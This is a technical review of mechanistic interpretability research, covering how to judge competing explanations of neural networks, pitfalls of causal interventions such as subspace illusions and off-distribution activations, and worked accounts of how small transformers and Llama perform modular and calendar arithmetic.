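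They also separate the information needed to describe a network's parts from the information needed to make sense of those parts, which depends on the reader. Under their parsimony criterion, rewriting a network in simpler pieces improves the explanation only if it reduces the first amount by more than it increases the second. A rewrite that shortens the description by 300 bits makes the explanation worse if the new pieces take 400 more bits to explain. One of their examples is a rewrite that replaces linear parts with more compact non-linear ones.

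Nobody knows how to measure how hard an explanation is for a reader to understand. Gauderis and colleagues show that a shorter description always gives a better explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to understand. The result is valid, but it assumes a ranking of what people find easy, which is a large part of what we don't know how to measure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues doubt that simplicity could settle which explanation to choose even if we could measure it. In their experiments it didn't single out one explanation, and they ask whether anyone should reject a completely different account of a network because it uses one more neuron.

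### Treating several accounts as one

Perhaps we don't need a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues mention this example and say that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could be content with several explanations of it.

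Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to ask whether two networks work in the same way, without first having to describe how either one works.

The test makes variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the test doesn't distinguish the two networks.

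Sun and Toneva tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks. On the indirect object task, Pythia models and GPT-2 models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently.

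The scores are useful for deciding whether an explanation of a small model carries over to a large one. They are less useful for choosing between the two algorithms that fit the XOR network. Those algorithms would be inequivalent if some other network implemented only one of them. We can use the definition to show that two accounts differ only in wording, but not to decide which of two different accounts to believe.

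Comparing algorithms by their implementations also requires a limit on the maps allowed between an algorithm and a network. If any invertible map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that all algorithms for a task have nearly the same set of implementations, so sorting and counting would be treated as equivalent. Sun and Toneva's test avoids this by comparing activations linearly, but that brings back the assumption of linearity that the argument started from.

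### Stating the assumptions

If no restriction is clearly right, researchers can at least say which one they rely on. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want this to become a norm, as it is in econometrics. They propose that a paper say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, and name the strategy meant to identify the cause. They also want it to list the assumptions behind that strategy, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if they were false.

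For causal abstraction, they list two assumptions: the match between the network and the algorithm has to survive interventions, and the search has to find a match that was already there rather than produce a statistical artefact. Good scores don't establish either, as the untrained Pythia models show. A study like the one on Alpaca would also have to list linear storage as an assumption, so readers who doubt it would know what to challenge. Two groups could follow the norm and still defend incompatible algorithms, because it doesn't determine which assumptions are true.

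Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None ran a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three ran weaker checks. Five treated a good score as causal support without saying what else had to be true, and only two clearly distinguished the two. One person classified all the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so they don't present the figures as estimates for the whole field.

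In a larger check, two people coded 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section in any. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely show such a section. They agreed in just 57% of cases on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that an abstract is too short to tell.

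## When the intervention creates the effect it measures

A match between an algorithm and a network can also pass its tests because the swap activates a pathway that no ordinary input uses. The network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts only because of the intervention. This can happen when swapping along a single direction, so allowing only rotations doesn't prevent it.

### A direction that does more than its whole layer

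*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports such a case in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. In this task, the model has to end a sentence with the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for it. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

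Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on that MLP anyway, looking for one direction that carries the order of the names. They swapped the activation's component along this direction between sentences that differ only in name order. They then measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell, where preference is the difference between the two names' scores. A fall of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers either name.

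| Part replaced | Fall in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The model typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds cuts that to about 6.5 to 1. Yet replacing the whole MLP activation, which also replaces the coordinate on that direction, made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

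### The mechanism in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the order of the names, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every input, but the answer would change if it were 1. The base activation is (−1, 0), the source activation is (1, 0), and the direction is (1, 1)/√2.

The base's coordinate on this direction is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71, so the swap moves the base by 1.41 along it:

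(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1).

The second neuron is now 1, and the answer changes. If we replace the whole activation instead, we get (1, 0), the second neuron stays at 0, and the answer doesn't change. The swap along the diagonal has turned a difference in the first neuron into activity in the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

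If the direction makes an angle α with the first axis, the swap raises the second neuron by 2 × cos α × sin α. The increase is largest at 45 degrees, so training a direction only to change the answer favours an equal mixture of the two parts. In GPT-2, the disconnected part of the learned direction had length 0.65 and the rest had length 0.75, close to the 0.71 each would have in an equal mixture.

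An MLP layer has more than enough dimensions for such pairs. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output weights compress them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Information about the order of the names reaches the MLP through the residual stream, so activity along some of those dimensions probably correlates with the order. Other directions in the MLP can change the part of the stream that the name-copying heads take as input. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

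The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping the activation along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. In many layers, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction, so it too could work by activating a dormant pathway.

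### Splitting the direction

Researchers can detect this problem by splitting a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then repeating the swap along the first part alone. In the two-neuron layer, the part that affects later layers points along (0, 1). The base and source activations are both 0 along it, so the swap changes nothing. The other part points along (1, 0), and a swap along it changes only a neuron that has no effect on the output. A swap along the diagonal changes the output only because the diagonal combines both parts.

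When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that the rest of the model reads, the fall in preference shrank from 46.7% to 13.5% in GPT-2's MLP. In the residual stream, it shrank only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They had to approximate the residual-stream test because later components together read every dimension of the stream, so they counted as "read" only what the three main name-copying heads can read.

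### Wu and colleagues' reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as ordinary features of information spread over many neurons. Activations vary across inputs along many directions, and nothing restricts that variation to directions that affect later layers. A genuine representation will therefore usually include a component that later weights map to zero.

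Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper. On an input x, its three hidden neurons are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which is x, so the third neuron carries the signal. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third neuron gives an output of 5, as it should. But the read part of that neuron's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and when they put this into the swap formula, the output is only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the correct direction.

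This calculation is flawed because the formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. If we rescale the direction to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the swap gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.

Even so, the test doesn't work on this network. The supposedly illusory direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Swapping along it gives (3, 2, 1), which also produces an output of 5. Its read part, once rescaled, is the same (0, 0.89, 0.45), so it passes the test too. The test can't distinguish the two directions because the neuron with the real signal belongs to the same layer, whereas in GPT-2 the real signal goes around the MLP through the residual stream.

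The two groups also disagree about the evidence. Wu and colleagues treat an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find anything, since the model gets the task right over 90% of the time. They add that the preference measure can mislead, because it halves when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but a drop in the odds from 33:1 to 6.5:1 is much larger. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three shifts of this size would be enough to change the answer.

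The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only makes the model output the source's answer would pass this test but would probably fail on any other fact.

### Hidden route or cancelling signals

We can also describe the two-neuron layer using p, the coordinate on (1, 1)/√2, and q, the coordinate on (1, −1)/√2. On every input p equals q, so the second neuron, (p − q)/√2, is zero. In this description, p and q both carry the order of the names, later weights act on both, and the swap makes them differ by changing only p. This is the same arithmetic in different coordinates, so no intervention on the layer can refute it.

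Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule out this reading for any particular MLP. They find it unlikely because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. The result with random weights also counts against it, since training never shaped those weights. They also assume that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units. In the toy network, a rotation of the hidden layer can give the illusory direction the role of the third neuron, but in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

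Ordinary inputs could provide better evidence. If p and q differ on some sentences, and the answer changes as a result, the network does use this route. If they never differ, only the interventions support that claim. The direction might still be useful for controlling the model, but it would be a poor account of how the model finds the name without intervention.

### Activations that no input produces

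The activation (0, 1) in the two-neuron layer never occurs without an intervention. The researcher swapped in a coordinate from a real input, but no real input produces that coordinate together with the rest of the base activation. Satchel Grant and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce such unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

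They also measured three methods on real models: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping activations along the learned rotation in Alpaca. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues call some of these divergences harmless. The simplest is a change along a direction that later weights ignore. Another is a change to a quantity when only its sign matters. Suppose two quantities are (1, 2) on some inputs and (3, 6) on others, and the network uses only the sign of the second. A swap can create (3, 2), which never occurs naturally, but the second quantity is still positive, so the output doesn't change. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested, because a change that doesn't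 affect the answer may still affect the steps in between.

Divergence is harmful when it activates something that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a network with three hidden neurons assigns an input to class A if the neurons sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each activation from class B.

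| Activation | Hidden neurons | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, after the change | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the change | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers switch to A, but the first switch depends entirely on the third neuron, which no natural input activates. The intervention looks like a complete success if we judge it only by the answers.

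As a check, Grant and colleagues move the changed activations to the nearest mixture of the two natural A activations. The switch disappears, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture is the halfway point, which no input produces either and which the network doesn't assign to A. The check therefore also removes the second switch, which used a neuron that class A normally uses.

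An intervention can also do damage that appears only in contexts other than the ones tested. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. After the intervention, the network answers C whenever this number is above 0.75, though without the intervention no value below 1 can produce that answer. Tests that use only values below 0.75 would miss the change.

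Their remedy is to add a penalty to the search for directions. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and use this average as a target. The search then minimises

task loss + ε × (½ × squared distance from the target − ½ × cosine similarity to it),

where ε sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-neuron layer, the target is (1, 0). The misleading swap gives (0, 1) instead, for a penalty of 1, while a perfect match would score −0.5.

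In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained directions using only a version of the penalty, which cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. These directions also worked better on groups of classes absent from training. The results are encouraging, but the artificial task is very simple. The penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden route. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

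### Causes that a single intervention misses

Interventions can also make a component look irrelevant when it isn't. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that the usual comparison of what happens with and without a component misses causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect.

Suppose components A and B can each be 0 or 1, and the network outputs yes if at least one of them is 1. In one version, both are 1 on the input we test. In another, B is a backup that is 1 only when A is 0.

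| Intervention | Each suffices (A = 1, B = 1) | B is a backup (A = 1, B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Set A to 0 | Yes | Yes, because B switches on |
| Set B to 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Set both to 0 | No | No |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at its ordinary value | Yes | No |

In both versions, changing one component at a time suggests that neither matters. Changing both shows that at least one does, but only the last row distinguishes the versions. In the second version, only A contributes on an ordinary run, and B contributes only after the researcher removes A. Wang and colleagues found components like B in GPT-2, where backup heads act much like the main name-copying heads once those are removed.

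A signal can also be spread so widely that searching one part at a time misses it. Layer 8 of GPT-2 carries much of the signal for the order of the names, but when Wu and colleagues searched its attention heads one by one, every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored under 20%, and accuracy approached its full level only as the researchers added the others.

Mueller also warns that causal dependence in networks is generally not transitive. If A affects B and B affects the answer, A may still not affect the answer. For example, suppose A can only move B between 1 and 2, and the network answers yes whenever B is above zero. Changing A changes B, and forcing B to 0 changes the answer, but changing A never changes the answer. Someone who builds a circuit by testing one link at a time could include a path that has no effect on the output.

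### Checks on a successful swap

One assumption behind activation patching, according to Lin and Liu, is that the swap doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. The following checks, ordered roughly from least to most demanding, test that assumption and look for causes that single swaps miss.

1. Swap the whole component that contains the direction. If this does nothing while the direction alone has a large effect, the direction is suspect.
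2. Split the direction into the parts that later weights read and ignore, rescale the read part to length 1, and swap along it alone. Most of the effect should remain.
3. Look for the same variable in the residual stream, which a signal can't bypass as it can bypass an MLP.
4. Compare the activations after the swap with natural ones, and look for neurons that are active only after the swap.
5. Repeat the swap in contexts that differ in ways the algorithm treats as irrelevant.
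6. Change suspected components together as well as separately, and repeat each removal with possible backups held at their ordinary values.

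## What complete accounts of small arithmetic networks look like

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a network in terms of directions in networks that do modular addition. Modular addition is clock arithmetic with any number p in place of 12. The answer is a + b, or a + b − p if the sum is p or more. The task has few enough inputs that a researcher can check a claim on every one.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113. The network takes a, b and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 candidate answers. It has a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, with over 220,000 weights in total. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly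 too.

### Adding numbers as angles

The network places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next means turning by the angle w = 2πk/p, so the number a sits at (cos(wa), sin(wa)). A full turn leads back to the start, which takes care of subtracting p. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into their sines and cosines on each circle.
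2. The attention and MLP layers find the position of a + b from two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights score each candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this is a weighted sum of the two numbers from step 2.
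4. The network adds up the scores from all the circles and answers with the highest.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, for which the right answer is 1. On the circle with k = 1, 3 sits at (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 at (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give

(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62 and
(0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78,

and (0.62, 0.78) is where 1 sits. The scores are as follows.

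| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 score fairly close to it because they are its neighbours on the circle. It has different neighbours on the second circle, so adding the two scores widens its lead over the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. The trained network relies on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

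### What the ablations showed

If the account is right, the MLP's neurons should represent the position of a + b along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues obtained these directions from the output weights and found that the matching sine or cosine explained 93 to 98% of the variation along each. They then changed the network in several ways and measured its cross-entropy loss. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

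| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

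Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else improves its performance. The replacements are stronger evidence than the removals because each formula had to give a suitable value for every pair of inputs.

This account does well by the standards set out earlier. It is causal, it holds on the 70% of pairs that the network never saw in training, and it is far simpler than the network's 220,000 weights. It also helps explain how the network learned. The network memorised its training pairs early on but began to answer new pairs correctly only around 10,000 passes through the data later, a delay called grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much of the network's performance had depended on them earlier in training. The circles formed between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on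 new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

Nanda and colleagues couldn't have used this measurement to predict when the jump would come, because it requires frequencies that are known only at the end of training. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one, and used this explanation to predict correctly that a network could also lose the general solution after learning it, or learn it only partly.

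The main gap is in step 2. Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its neurons multiply sines by cosines using only addition and a ReLU.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that finding the circles isn't enough to tell how a network adds. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed so that a and b always counted equally. Both stored numbers on circles and added perfectly, but only the first used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock.

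The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and ordinary attention can help with that. The network with fixed attention can only average the two points before the MLP. It uses what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, because it works with points inside the circle. The midpoint of a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, and the MLP doubles that angle. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling the angle leads to 8, which is 1. The final score for each candidate is

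|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor, which the clock doesn't have, is the pizza's weakness. It is 0.62 for 3 and 5. For 3 and 6, which sit almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is only 0.22, so every candidate's score shrinks and noise matters more. On the circle with doubled frequency, the factor for 3 and 6 is 0.90, so a second circle can make up for the small factor on the first.

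Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart.

| Test | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to a's and b's embeddings (the pizza predicts 100%) | 33% | 99% |
| Variation in the right answer's score among pairs with equal a − b, relative to all pairs (the pizza predicts a low value) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 100% | 91% |

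With only one circle left in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. The clock formula therefore describes this network poorly, but someone who hadn't thought of the pizza formula could easily have taken 75% for success.

Networks shifted gradually from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention increased, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks in between use both. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper doesn't explain their algorithms. The best-understood network in the field may therefore not be typical even of networks that perform the same arithmetic.

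*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For instance, every number below 15 has its own combination of remainders after division by 3 and by 5. This has no exact counterpart for a prime modulus such as 59, but a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to a number also responds to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 4 away. Each group of neurons narrows down the answer differently, and together the groups identify it.

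I think the dispute is still about more than wording. An algorithm whose only intermediate variables are the angles of a + b fits both networks reasonably well. Adding the midpoint as a variable makes the algorithm fit the pizza network but not the clock network, and also predicts which pairs will be difficult for the pizza network.

### How the neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied the missing explanation of the MLP in the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had run the MLP on every input and established that it doubles the angle. That result is close to a lookup table, and Yip and colleagues count it as no understanding of what happens inside the MLP.

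They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has a preferred angle φ. It responds most when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it writes to the output at almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If θ is half the angle of a + b and ψ is the angle of the candidate c, the combined output approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(ψ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − ψ),

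where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, which is how students first learn to approximate an integral.

For the right answer, the integral is 0.67. Six evenly spaced neurons, with one pointing exactly along the midpoint, approximate it as 0.52, twelve as 0.72, and 24 as 0.68. The network has 512 neurons to share among a handful of frequencies, which is enough for a decent approximation.

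Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also used it to prove a bound on the MLP's error without running every input, which the earlier descriptions didn't allow. In their analysis, the doubled frequencies compensate for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these frequencies but thought they hardly affected the final answer.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks mathematically and traces the particular frequencies a network ends up with to its random initial weights. Someone who knew only the task could therefore predict that the network would use circles, but not which frequencies they would have.

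### Networks that combine permutations

Addition modulo p is a group operation, which combines two elements of a set into a third and can always be undone. Multiplication modulo a prime is another, if zero is left out. An earlier study of networks trained on multiplication found that they used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looks for circles after reordering the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For 3 × 5, the exponents are 1 and 5, which add up to 6, and the sixth power of 3 is 1. No structure is visible in the usual order, but the clock reappears when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

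Researchers have disagreed more seriously about permutations, which are ways of reordering objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and the task is to name the single permutation that has the same effect as two in a row. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of small network on this task and came to different conclusions:

- Chughtai and colleagues thought that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate.
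- Stander and colleagues thought that it works by elimination. One neuron might deal with all permutations that move the first object to third place. Its two inputs cancel if the right answer belongs to that set. If they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of permutations outside the set.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argue that both groups correctly described single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In the networks they could explain, a typical set of neurons uses five vectors, spaced as far apart as possible in four dimensions. Permuting the objects permutes these vectors in the same way. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has its own neuron, or several neurons that share the job.

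To score a candidate z for the inputs x and y, let g be what is left of z after undoing x and y. If z is right, g leaves everything in place. The score is

−Σ (b · gb′) × ReLU(v · (b − b′)),

where b and b′ run over the five vectors and v is a fixed vector. A vector's product with itself is 1, and its product with any of the others is −0.25. If g moves nothing, the pairs with b = b′ drop out because b − b′ is zero, and the other pairs can only add to the score. If g moves b′ onto a different vector b, their product becomes 1, and the pair counts against z. So the right answer gets the highest score.

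This account also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another. The common one needs five vectors and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and so 100 neurons.

The dispute is an example of weak causal evidence. Stander and colleagues ran interventions whose results fit their account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not work by elimination in the proposed way, and the results pointed in the same direction. Evidence for an account has to rule out rival explanations, and these interventions didn't.

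### Scoring an account by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the compact proofs mentioned earlier as a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. An account is better by this test if it allows a shorter proof that guarantees higher accuracy.

They tried this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number usually has the most effect on the output. The table gives averages over 151 networks, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

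| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Treat the paths through the network separately, and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use how the head weights and copies numbers | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The second proof is millions of times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third loses much more because the account ignores small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that they do as much damage as possible. For example, the attention weights come from a product of four matrices. The product is very close to the simple pattern in the account, but simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the worst about how the errors combine makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there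 is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. For their proof, they build an idealised network that follows the account exactly. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and differences between the two networks' scores can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must be right on that input. If the differences could reduce the lead by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee a right answer, though the network may still give one.

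The account based on sets of vectors guaranteed an average accuracy of 50%, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for most of the others. The researchers found that many of the networks where the guarantee failed did not follow their account. In some, the vector v changed from one pair to another instead of staying fixed, and others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. A proof based on elimination guaranteed nothing for any network.

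A high guarantee is strong evidence for an account, because it depends on the network's actual weights and covers every input. A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against one, because the researcher may have assumed the worst where it wasn't necessary. The zeros therefore don't show that Stander and colleagues found nothing. The proofs are also about accuracy, so they measure how well an account supports a prediction about the network's answers and don't separately check each intermediate step. I think the proofs were most useful here for showing Wu, Jaburi and colleagues that they understood only about half of their networks.

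### Addition in pretrained models

Large language models learn much more than addition, so they could easily add by some other method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (2025) that several mid-sized models use something like the clock. On their account, a model stores a number on a helix made up of circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight direction that tracks the number's size. The model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with interventions, including replacing real activations with ones computed from a fitted helix.

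The periods suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit, and the one with period 2 encodes whether the number is odd or even. A circle with period 100 barely separates a sum of 22 from 23, but the circle with period 2 puts them on opposite sides. The second frequency brought the same benefit in the example with p = 7. A model that adds in this way might not need a separate variable for the carried 1, which may help explain why nobody convincingly located one in Llama.

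In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model, Llama-3.1 8B, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" When the number added is at most one full cycle, it gets 82% of such questions right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Because the model stores months on a circle, the obvious guess is that it uses the clock with p = 12.

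Distributed alignment search first located where the model combines its inputs. If the source prompt asks for six months after October and the base prompt asks for two months after April, copying the source's starting month into the base should produce December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month or the number added worked over 95% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work. The same layer mattered for ordinary addition. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle of months appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

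Swaps between different tasks were more revealing:

- From addition to months. Patching from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February, the fourteenth month if one keeps counting. For months this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly, and for weekdays and hours it worked at least 40% of the time.
- From months to addition. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

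The second result rules out the clock with p = 12. On that clock, 3 and 15 are the same point, but questions with these two sums produced different numbers after the swap. Llama therefore computes 6 + 8 = 14 first and later turns 14 into February. When it answered incorrectly, the swap still revealed the right sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The periods that Feucht and colleagues found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) also explain the answer of 114. They all divide 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same point on every circle.

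They then trained probes for these circles on addition problems alone and used the probes to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked, which is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. But it required making the circles ten times their natural size, which made the activations very unlike those that real questions produce. The steering is therefore weaker evidence than the swaps of what the model ordinarily does.

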